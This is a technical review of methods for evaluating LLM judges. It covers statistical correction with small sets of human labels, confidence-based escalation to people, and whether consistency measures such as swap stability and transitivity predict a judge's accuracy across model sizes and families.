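A few human labels can correct a judge's overall score. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge grades many answers, people grade a small random sample, and the gap between their results on that sample is added to the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 200, it passes 79% and people pass 89%. The judge seems 10 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 90%.

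The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, but it is precise only if the judge's verdicts closely follow the human ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method based on a random sample can beat a tuned version of PPI for pass-or-fail grades. Its benefit has a ceiling:

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, and τ is how many human labels each one is worth when combined with the judge's grades. If τ is 1.5, then 100 human labels plus the judge are as good as 150 human labels alone.

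The main theorem limits ρ. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and AG the share of the judge's grades that are correct. If 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, so τ ≤ 2. A judge that is no more accurate than the model can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

The reason is that a good model rarely fails, and a judge no better than the model makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them:

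| Where the judge makes its mistakes | Answers it fails | Of these, really wrong | ρ² | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on correct answers | 200 | 100 | 0.44 | 180 |
| Half on correct answers, half on wrong ones | 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 125 |
| All on wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Even in the best of these cases, only half of the answers the judge fails are really wrong.

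The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 8. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias or choose which answers people should label.

In pairwise comparisons, b is the model's win rate, which is often near 50%, so most judges are accurate enough that the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the first formula still does. For a model that wins half its comparisons and a judge whose mistakes don't favour either side, ρ is 2AG − 1. A judge with 80% accuracy gives a τ of at most 1.56, and τ can exceed 2 only if the judge's accuracy is above 85%.

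Dorner and colleagues measured this ceiling on MMLU and MT-Bench. When they used the judge's printed verdicts, it was below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities raised it, but not above 2 for a model stronger than the judge. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it still applies to better judges if the models they grade improve just as fast.

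### Grading questions the judge can't answer

A judge that is better than a model overall can still be worse on particular questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected expert verdicts on whether 1,200 model answers were correct. The questions came from MT-Bench and a new benchmark on business and finance. One question asks for a comparison of three ways to report one company's ownership interest in another.

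Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Average agreement can hide this if the judge can answer most of the test questions. Giving the judges answers written by experts largely fixed the problem. With good references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

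Having a judge write its own answer key reduced GPT-4's mistakes in grading maths, but the key helps only when the judge can solve the problem. An expert's key requires human work, but the same key can be used to grade every model that answers the question.

### What a few labels buy

Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, on Chrome for Developers, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples. That many is enough to expose a poor judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge agrees with people on 40 of 50 examples, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 67% to 89%. *Build an expert judge*, on the same site, adds that 30 labels from an expert are far better than 300 from non-experts, though a judge tuned to one expert will inherit that person's biases.

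Labels can also correct the judge's scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It would give a model with 20% correct answers a score of 42%, and a model with 95% correct answers a score of 87%. If θ is the true share and p is the judge's figure, then:

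p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), so θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6

Human labels provide estimates of the judge's two error rates. If these estimates are accurate, a similar formula works even for a judge that gets every verdict backwards. Lee and colleagues also widen the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in the estimates.

That uncertainty is large when labels are few. If people find 20 failures in their sample and the judge caught 17 of them, a 75% credible interval for the share of failures it catches runs from about 72% to 91%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within intervals like this one. The bounds prevent implausible estimates, but introduce some bias when an interval doesn't contain the true rate.

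The method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Because the errors are squared, a 30% reduction means the typical error is only about 16% smaller.

Choosing which examples to label also helps. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It first measures how well the judge correlates with several other models on the whole dataset, which needs no human labels. People then label whichever of 20 random subsets has the correlation closest to the overall value. If the overall correlation is 0.70, for example, they would label a subset with 0.69 rather than one with 0.55.

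Across 15 datasets, this method cut the average estimation error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%, compared with labelling a random subset. On a medical dataset, it saved $1,041.67 in expert time. The method works only if a subset that is typical for the other models is also typical for people, which may not be true where the models share a blind spot. But people still grade the chosen answers, so the judge's agreement with other models is never used in place of its agreement with people.

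Xu and colleagues applied their length correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with a few trusted verdicts at least as well as the original ranking did. These verdicts can come from people or a much stronger judge. With ten or more verdicts, this check never turned the correction on where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 verdicts, it turned the correction on in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

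*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, compares voting by a panel of LLM judges with a correction based on human labels. Fourteen judges checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The worst error was 14.8% with majority voting, 2.8% when four objections were enough to reject feedback, and 1.2% with the correction, which used about 200 hours of human labelling. The four-vote rule runs without labels, but a team would need labels to know whether four is a good threshold for its own panel.

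### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Human labels can supply the threshold that SCUR lacks. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) starts with a cheap judge, which gives a verdict on each pair and its confidence in that verdict. If the confidence is below the threshold, a stronger judge evaluates the pair. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a team can send the pair to a person.

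To set a threshold, the method starts with a very high one and counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the labelled pairs above it. It then calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate and keeps lowering the threshold as long as the bound stays within the user's limit.

More labels give a tighter upper bound on the disagreement rate. One disagreement in 20 pairs is a rate of 5%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is 18%. Twelve disagreements in 200 pairs is a rate of 6%, with an upper bound of about 9%. A team that wants at most 10% disagreement could therefore rely on the second result but not the first.

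The table shows the results for summaries of online posts, with a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo:

| Target agreement with people | Actual agreement | Pairs that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

At the 90% target, people would have to grade the remaining 44% of pairs. The method reached this target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while GPT-4 Turbo with a rule-of-thumb threshold reached it in 42%.

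The guarantee holds on average over pairs like those in the labelled set, so it may fail on a new kind of question. Dorner and colleagues add that a judge that abstains more often on one model's answers can distort a comparison between models. Having people grade the skipped pairs instead of dropping them would avoid this distortion.

Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges also combines human and label-free checks, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It has three parts:

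- Score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- Compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most outputs are valid.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and compare at least two different models on the same output.

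Only the second part needs human labels, and it is also the only one that would catch a bias the judges share.

### People are inconsistent too

Feng and colleagues object that human labels bring in human bias and are too slow to collect at scale. They also tested people on SAGE's hard set and found an IPI of 0.332, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 0.331 and worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.250. This seems to suggest that the best judges are already more consistent than people.

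But the human and model figures aren't directly comparable, because each model judged both orders of a pair, while different people judged the two orders. The human figure measures how often two people disagreed, so it could be just as high even if every person were perfectly consistent. A fair test would show both orders to the same person, or compare the human figure with how often two models disagree.

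Disagreement between people is still a reason not to treat one person's verdict as the truth. If there were no ties and people made independent mistakes, an IPI of 0.332 would mean that each person was right about 79% of the time. As with a panel of judges, a majority vote among people would reduce random mistakes but not shared bias. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model they grade.

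### Replacing labels with assumptions

Another reply is that a good assumption can replace labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect graders, as Dawid–Skene does. It assumes that their errors are independent once we account for the true label and for observable features of each text, such as how hard it is to classify. This is more plausible than assuming independence after accounting for the true label alone. In simulations, the method used no labels, and its estimates had little bias and its confidence intervals were about as reliable as intended. Judges could still share a bias that the text features don't capture, and the paper recommends using the method alongside checks with labels.

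A bolder claim comes from de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, who offers a proof that a judge is trustworthy without any labelled data. De Wynter's No-Data Algorithm adapts an idea from cryptography, in which someone proves that they know a secret by answering random challenges:

1. The judge labels an item as 0 or 1.
2. It produces a second item that should give the same results on a rubric.
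3. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether parts of the two items match on each criterion, and the other checks whether the full rubric results are identical.
4. The judge must pass several rounds in a row.

According to the proof, a judge that doesn't know the correct label has a (1/4)^r chance of passing r rounds, or 1 in 64 for three rounds. This seems too low, because a judge that could always pass one challenge but never the other would pass each round half the time, and all three rounds 1 time in 8.

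More importantly, neither challenge uses the label. The proof assumes that the correct label follows from the rubric by some rule, such as a majority of the criteria, but the verifier never checks whether the judge applies that rule. A judge could apply every criterion correctly, give the wrong label every time and still pass both challenges.

De Wynter's results show that the gap matters. In the first experiment, a decision tree (a simple classifier) and OpenAI's o3-mini labelled strings of zeros and ones. The rubrics had criteria such as whether a string contained an even number of ones.

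| Evaluator | Rubric | Accuracy | Items on which it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Familiar | 62.2% | 100% |
| o3-mini | Familiar | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| Decision tree | Unfamiliar | 54.2% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | Unfamiliar | 60.6% | 28.0% |

On the familiar rubric, the decision tree passed every time but mislabelled 38% of the items. It also passed more often than o3-mini, which was almost always right. The pass rate distinguished familiar rubrics from unfamiliar ones, but it did not measure accuracy.

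The second experiment was closer to ordinary judging. GPT-4.1 assessed chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, and the same model, given a different prompt, served as the verifier. GPT-4.1 passed the verifier's check on about 87% of items with the right rubric and about 1% with the wrong one. Its accuracy with the right rubric was 76%. De Wynter had chosen the prompts by testing them against human labels, so the experiment depended on labelled data.

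De Wynter acknowledges that the results are only as good as the rubric. The test may still be useful for rejecting a judge that can't follow a rubric before anyone spends time labelling its answers. A judge that passes would still need the human check.

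## Does a more consistent judge make fewer mistakes?

A judge that contradicts itself has certainly made mistakes. It is less obvious that a judge with fewer contradictions has made fewer mistakes, or that removing contradictions makes a judge more accurate.

### What contradictions prove

Feng and colleagues point out that a judge makes at least as many errors as its TOV, the fewest verdicts that must change to produce a ranking. If six answers have a correct ranking, correcting every wrong verdict would produce it, so the number of wrong verdicts can't be smaller than the TOV. By this reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 13.6% of its verdicts wrong on SAGE's hard set.

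Disagreement between judges also sets a minimum error rate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, different judges gave the same verdict 76% of the time. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must average at least 12%.

Neither argument sets a maximum. Take a judge that always prefers the longer answer, and have it compare six answers to one question:

| Answer | Correct rank | Words | Judge's rank |
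|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 150 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 260 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 90 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 200 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 60 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 120 | 4 |

This judge gives the same verdict in both orders and on every repeat, and its verdicts always form a ranking, so its IPI and TOV are both 0. Yet it gets 5 of the 15 pairs wrong, which makes 10 of its 30 verdicts wrong. A second judge might get 11 pairs right in both orders and give a different verdict in each order on the other 4. Its TOV would be 4, which looks much worse, but only 4 of its 30 verdicts would be wrong.

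Some early judges came close to the first case. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. All three judges had correctly called identical answers a tie, so testing them only on identical answers would not have revealed the problem.

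Maths is another case where consistency can be misleading. In the same paper, verdicts stayed the same on 86% of maths pairs when the two answers switched places, compared with only 42% of writing pairs. Yet GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to maths questions.

A little algebra shows when consistency helps. Suppose every pair has a correct winner and the judge always names one. If its verdict on a pair changes with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Let s be the share of stable pairs that the judge gets right. Then:

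accuracy = IPI / 2 + (1 − IPI) × s

With an IPI of 0.4 and an s of 0.8, accuracy is 68%. If a better prompt lowers IPI to 0.2 and s stays at 0.8, accuracy rises to 74%. But the newly stable pairs are probably close calls, and the judge may do worse on them. If it gets only half of them right, accuracy stays at 68%, and if it gets a third right, accuracy falls to 65%.

Making a judge more consistent improves its accuracy only if the newly stable verdicts are right more than half the time. A fully inconsistent judge (an IPI of 1) is right exactly half the time, while a fully consistent one (an IPI of 0) can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, so greater consistency can also make a judge less accurate than chance.

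### The link across models

In practice, judges that contradict themselves less do tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues compared 13 models' SAGE scores with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks and found these rank correlations:

| | IPI | TOV |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.890 | 0.879 |

The labelled tests used different answers from those used to measure consistency. The comparison with LLMBar used scores from SAGE's easy set, and in RewardBench 2 the judge had to pick the best of four answers instead of comparing two. This makes the result more impressive, because consistency and accuracy are partly linked automatically when both are measured on the same verdicts, since every contradiction contains an error.

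For typical data, a rank correlation of 0.89 means that IPI puts about six out of seven pairs of models in the right order, and a correlation of 0.80 means about four out of five. IPI would be useful for shortlisting judges without labels.

However, 13 models is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the LLMBar correlation is wide, from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The models also come from only six companies, so they are not 13 independent cases. TOV adds little because it mostly repeats IPI.

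The larger problem is that more capable models tend to be better at everything, so general ability might explain both their consistency and their accuracy. If so, a general knowledge test could predict judging errors just as well as IPI does. Feng and colleagues don't report whether IPI still predicts errors among models of similar ability.

IPI and TOV also correlated with the width of the confidence intervals in a chatbot ranking, at 0.64 and 0.60. This is evidence that consistent judges produce steadier rankings, though those rankings can still be wrong.

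### Repeating a verdict and surviving a swap

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains human preferences, JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench contains pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

Their best-known finding, which they call the consistency–bias paradox, is that a judge can be highly consistent and still favor one position. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each matched their own most common verdict more than 99% of the time, yet Qwen had a position bias of 0.192 and Gemini 0.125. Position bias is measured as the distance from an even split, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons.

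This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because every run used a temperature of 0, where even a poor judge repeats its verdicts. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeat runs at temperature 0 as part of a minimum test, but these runs mostly measure how stable the software is.

Their results for 17 of the judges allow a more useful comparison. The table shows how strongly two kinds of consistency correlate, by rank, with each judge's kappa against the reference verdicts:

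| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when the prompt is repeated | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Same verdict when the answers swap places | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Repeatability barely predicts accuracy on MT-Bench and predicts it only weakly on JudgeBench. Stability after a swap predicts accuracy well on both, and Feng and colleagues found similar correlations with a mostly different group of models. Part of this link is automatic because the swaps and the accuracy figures come from the same pairs. General ability is a confound here too.

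Even if consistency is a good predictor of accuracy, it leaves many errors undetected. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on 34% of pairs and changed its verdict on 25% when the answers were swapped. By the formula above, the changed verdicts account for about 13 points of the error. The other 21 points come from pairs it got wrong in both orders, which no swap test can find. This estimate is rough because it ignores ties. The general pattern also has exceptions. GPT-5.4 changed slightly fewer verdicts than Kimi K2.5 (10.5% vs. 12.1%) but made more errors (19% vs. 14%).

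### Accurate at what?

A judge's accuracy also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven judges moved by four places or more between some pair of benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one in the top three on all of them. (Norman and colleagues also count Claude Opus 4.6, but their own table puts it fourth on RewardBench, by 0.001.)

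Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the judges from 7th to 17th place are within 0.027 of one another in kappa, so a tiny difference can shift a judge by several places. On JudgeBench, the scores range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different skills, and a judge that predicts which answer people like may be poor at spotting a wrong proof.

A single consistency score can't match several rankings that disagree with one another, but swap tests on the benchmark itself do detect some of the differences. Llama's verdicts changed after a swap on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs. Minimax's changed on 18% of MT-Bench pairs and 16% of JudgeBench pairs, although JudgeBench was harder for most judges. Teams therefore have good reason to run swap tests on their own material instead of relying on a published score.

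### How ties affect the accuracy figures

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which they call "kappa deflation", to agreement by chance. This can be checked, because if there are only two verdicts and both are equally common, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The gap is then simply the judge's error rate. These are the averages for the 21 judges, in percentage points:

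| Benchmark | Reported gap | Gap that chance alone would produce |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| JudgeBench | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| RewardBench | 10.2 | 8.8 |

Chance explains most of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench but less than half of it on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is also the only one of the three whose human labels include ties, which count toward kappa but not the raw figure.

Ties also appear to lower agreement in Zheng and colleagues' older results for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. GPT-4's chance-corrected agreement with people is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance accounts for about 15 points of the 34-point gap, and ties probably explain most of the other 19.

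Disagreeing about a tie is a milder error than picking the worse answer. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas. Each gave the same verdict as people only 64% to 65% of the time, but avoided the opposite verdict 90% to 93% of the time. Two graders choosing at random among A, B and a tie would avoid opposite verdicts 78% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. People gave the same verdict as one another on just 44% of the comparisons.

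Noisy human verdicts also make a judge look less accurate than it is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people grade legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the people. Each LLM judge's scores correlated weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the LLM judges were consistent with a pattern shared among models, not with human judgment.

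That may be true, but the human scores are too noisy to establish it. If we treat 0.09 as the typical correlation between two people's scores, even a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of three people's scores. The judges' correlations were between a third and two thirds of that maximum.

### Why a good consistency score can't certify a judge

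A correlation across models helps someone choose between two judges, but not decide whether either is good enough to use. If every model in Feng and colleagues' test had made 20 more errors per 100 questions, the correlations would have been the same.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of a label-free score that doesn't distinguish a flawed judge from a perfect one. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points, deciding whether each point was present. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, nearly always by marking a missing point as present.

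Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for exams with right-or-wrong questions. It measures how far the items on a test agree about which students are strong. For K items whose verdicts have an average correlation of r, it is approximately:

KR-20 = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The result was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have got about 0.52, so that result doesn't show that a judge is poor.

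The KR-20 coefficient depends mainly on how much the answers vary in quality. When Zhu changed only this spread in simulations and kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 10% error rate got nearly the same coefficient (0.451) as a judge with a 20% error rate that graded a more varied set of answers (0.457).

Mistakes can even raise the score if they cluster. Claude's errors were concentrated within particular questions and answers, which raises KR-20 just as a genuine pattern in quality would. The coefficient was 0.522, but it would have averaged 0.470 if the errors had been scattered at random.

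Unlike KR-20, IPI tests the judge, because it is measured by swapping the answers. But its level also depends on the material being judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro's IPI was more than three times as high on SAGE's hard set as on its easy one, so no fixed threshold could separate good judges from bad ones. According to Zhu, a team without labels can test whether verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt, but it needs correct verdicts to learn how often the judge is right and in which direction it errs.

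### Does raising consistency raise accuracy?

People add a rubric or combine both orders to improve a particular judge. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models is weak evidence that this will work, because making one judge more consistent may not make it more accurate.

The most encouraging evidence comes from comparing prompts on the same model. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo reword each comparison prompt ten times, then tested several models on every version. For nearly all models and tasks, prompts whose verdicts changed less when the order of the options was swapped also agreed more closely with human judgments. The link was stronger for Llama-3-8B than for Gemma-2-9B. A team could therefore use the stability of verdicts to choose between prompts without human labels. However, the models tested were small and had severe position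 bias, so they had a lot to gain from reducing it.

Other experiments are less encouraging. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same. One likely reason is that the swap test used pairs of similar answers, both from GPT-3.5, so often neither was clearly better. The examples also made GPT-3.5 more consistent as a judge, but moved its bias from the first position to the second.

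Liu and colleagues also compared direct verdicts with verdicts after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows averages for ten models. Transitivity here is the share of five-item sets without a loop.

| Task | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries, direct | 65.6% | 90.8% | 66.2% |
| Comparing summaries, with reasoning | 65.5% | 64.1% | 63.8% |
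| Ranking documents, direct | 61.0% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| Ranking documents, with reasoning | 59.7% | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| Ordering events, direct | 68.4% | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| Ordering events, with reasoning | 62.2% | 69.6% | 73.0% |

For summaries, transitivity fell by 27 points while agreement with people barely changed. The changes that produced the extra loops must therefore have corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judge applied slightly different standards to each pair when it reasoned. For documents, verdicts changed less often when the pair was swapped, but they were slightly less accurate. All three measures fell together only for events.

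So transitivity seems to be a poor guide to whether a prompt change has helped. This is a problem for methods promoted mainly for reducing loops. TrustJudge's summed probabilities raised exact match as well as transitivity, but converting ties into wins could explain some of that gain.

The clearest test of the general idea comes from forecasting. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and everyone else a combined 70%, the forecasts can't both be right. As with judges, more consistent forecasters were more accurate, and for some checks the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9.

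Paleka and colleagues then built a system that removed such contradictions by adjusting related forecasts. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it was designed to pass, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. This is unsurprising because changing 50% and 70% to 40% and 60% makes the probabilities add up to 100% without adding any information about the election.

Judging differs from forecasting in that position bias is a known error with a known direction, so judging each pair in both orders can cancel it. The forecasting result is a better analogy for methods that force a set of verdicts into a ranking, since many different rankings would be equally consistent.

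### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers would need few labels to test whether a method that makes a judge more consistent also reduces its mistakes. They could run the same judge on the same pairs with and without the method, then label only the pairs on which its verdict changed. The other pairs contribute equally to accuracy in both runs.

The fixed rubric that Feng and colleagues tested lowered IPI enough to make about 670 more of the 9,750 pairs stable. People could grade a random 200 of the newly stable pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge is right on 60% of them, that is nearly three standard errors above a coin flip and would be good evidence that the rubric helps. At 10.4 minutes per comparison, the grading would take about 35 hours, or three times that with three people per pair.

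They would also need to label a sample of the pairs that became unstable or switched from one stable winner to the other. Otherwise a method that fixes some verdicts could look good even if it makes others worse.

The rubric should at least beat a coin flip, but a stricter baseline would pick the longer answer whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. This rule makes every verdict consistent without assessing quality. If the rubric is no more accurate than this rule on pairs where the longer answer is worse, the added consistency may only reflect a steadier preference for length.

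## Do the methods work across model sizes and architectures?

Even a clear result from that experiment would apply only to the judge tested. A team using a different judge needs to know whether a method also works on larger and smaller models, models from other companies, and reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Many methods also need verdict probabilities, which several of the newest models don't provide.

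### TrustJudge on four model families

Wang and colleagues report testing TrustJudge on 12 variants from the Llama, GPT, Qwen and Gemma families, but name only 11. The models range from Gemma-2-2B to Llama-3.1-70B and include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. According to the paper, the mean score reduced conflicts with pairwise comparisons (CR) in every family, and summing the probabilities from both orders reduced transitivity violations (NTR) across the models.

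More detailed results for three mid-sized judges support the claim about NTR better than the claim about CR. The table averages each judge's results over eight types of task, and its NTR figures are for sets of four answers.

| Judge | CR, printed score | CR, TrustJudge | NTR, usual rule | NTR, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 26.6% | 18.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
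| Gemma-2-9B | 11.6% | 8.2% | 12.5% | 3.8% |

NTR fell in all 24 combinations of judge and task. CR fell in 18, stayed the same in three and rose in three, all with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. That judge's average CR didn't improve, though averaging over pairs instead of tasks might give a different result. We would expect any method that turns ties into wins to lower NTR this uniformly, whatever the model.

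Small judges using summed probabilities often had fewer transitivity violations than much larger judges using the usual rule. Llama-3.1-8B's NTR for sets of four was 3.8%, compared with 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 11.7% for GPT-4o. Even Llama-3.2-3B had a lower NTR than GPT-4o, at 8.1%. CR improved less. Llama-3.1-8B's CR with TrustJudge was 23.8%, which was lower than GPT-4o's with printed scores (28.0%) but slightly higher than Llama-3.1-70B's (23.3%).

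The comparison is fairer when the large models use the method too. Llama-3.1-70B then again had lower CR and NTR than Llama-3.1-8B, but both models matched the reference verdict on about 82% of pairs. Under the usual rule, the larger model had led by almost five percentage points. Ties probably accounted for much of that gap.

Wang and colleagues also found that Gemma judges were more consistent than Qwen judges of similar size, and that the 9B Gemma was more consistent than the 27B. They give no reason for either result. The judges may differ partly because their results cover different pairs. In the test by task, the conflict ratios for writing are consistent with samples of 37 pairs for Gemma-2-9B, 155 for Llama-3.1-8B and 210 for Qwen2.5-7B (or multiples of these). If harder pairs were dropped from Gemma's sample, its conflict ratio would look better than it should.

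Gemma's lead over Qwen also disappeared when the judges rated factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Gemma-2-27B had a CR of 49.4% with printed scores and 44.3% with TrustJudge, compared with 45.7% and 37.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. These comparisons aren't a good reason to choose a Gemma model, or a smaller model, as a judge.

### A reasoning model that judged badly

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, was far less consistent than Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with the same architecture:

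| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CR, printed score | 29.73% | 58.75% |
| CR, G-Eval | 25.31% | 53.63% |
| CR, TrustJudge | 23.75% | 49.28% |
| NTR for sets of four, usual rule | 20.26% | 44.61% |
| NTR for sets of four, summed | 3.79% | 11.43% |

TrustJudge lowered the reasoning model's CR by 9.5 percentage points, more than it lowered Llama's, but the final CR was still far above Llama's starting point. A CR of 49% is close to chance. Fine-grained scores rarely tie, so random scores would contradict about half the comparisons that have a winner and nearly all those that end in a tie. Unless many comparisons ended in ties, this model's scores barely predicted which answer it picked in a direct comparison.

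Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost its ability to judge during reinforcement learning on maths. They didn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. DeepSeek made the model by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and used no reinforcement learning on the small model. The base version never had the instruction training that the Llama judge received, so it may have had little judging ability to lose. And in SAGE, the full-size DeepSeek-R1's judgments were more stable than those of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 when the order of the answers was swapped.

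The test settings may have contributed to this result. Wang and colleagues list a temperature of 1 and a limit of 2,048 tokens per output. A reasoning model can use up that many tokens before it reaches a verdict, and random sampling at that temperature can change the verdict. Counting the missing verdicts and repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much the settings mattered. Until someone does this, it would be premature to extend the result from one small model to reasoning models in general.

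### A larger judge or a newer one?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, compares two ways to upgrade a judge: switching to a larger model and switching to a newer release. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They also used two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference. In the first three tests below, the judge compares pairs of answers, and in the fourth it gives a score on a three-level scale.

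| Test | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Larger Qwen3 models did clearly better on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On the other two benchmarks, the largest model scored below the smallest, but the differences could be noise. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from moving from the smallest model to the 4-billion-parameter one, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. The researchers ran 18 significance tests comparing neighbouring sizes or releases. After correction for multiple tests, only the increase to 4 billion parameters made a significant difference, on both LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

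Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next. The significance tests compare only consecutive releases, so they don't rule out small gains adding up over several. But a team can't assume that the next release of its judge model will judge better.

The stronger judges were less biased on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax models. The newest release, M2.7, had the highest MiniMax rate, at 14.7%. Verbosity bias, which the researchers measured by adding the same harmless padding to answers, was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

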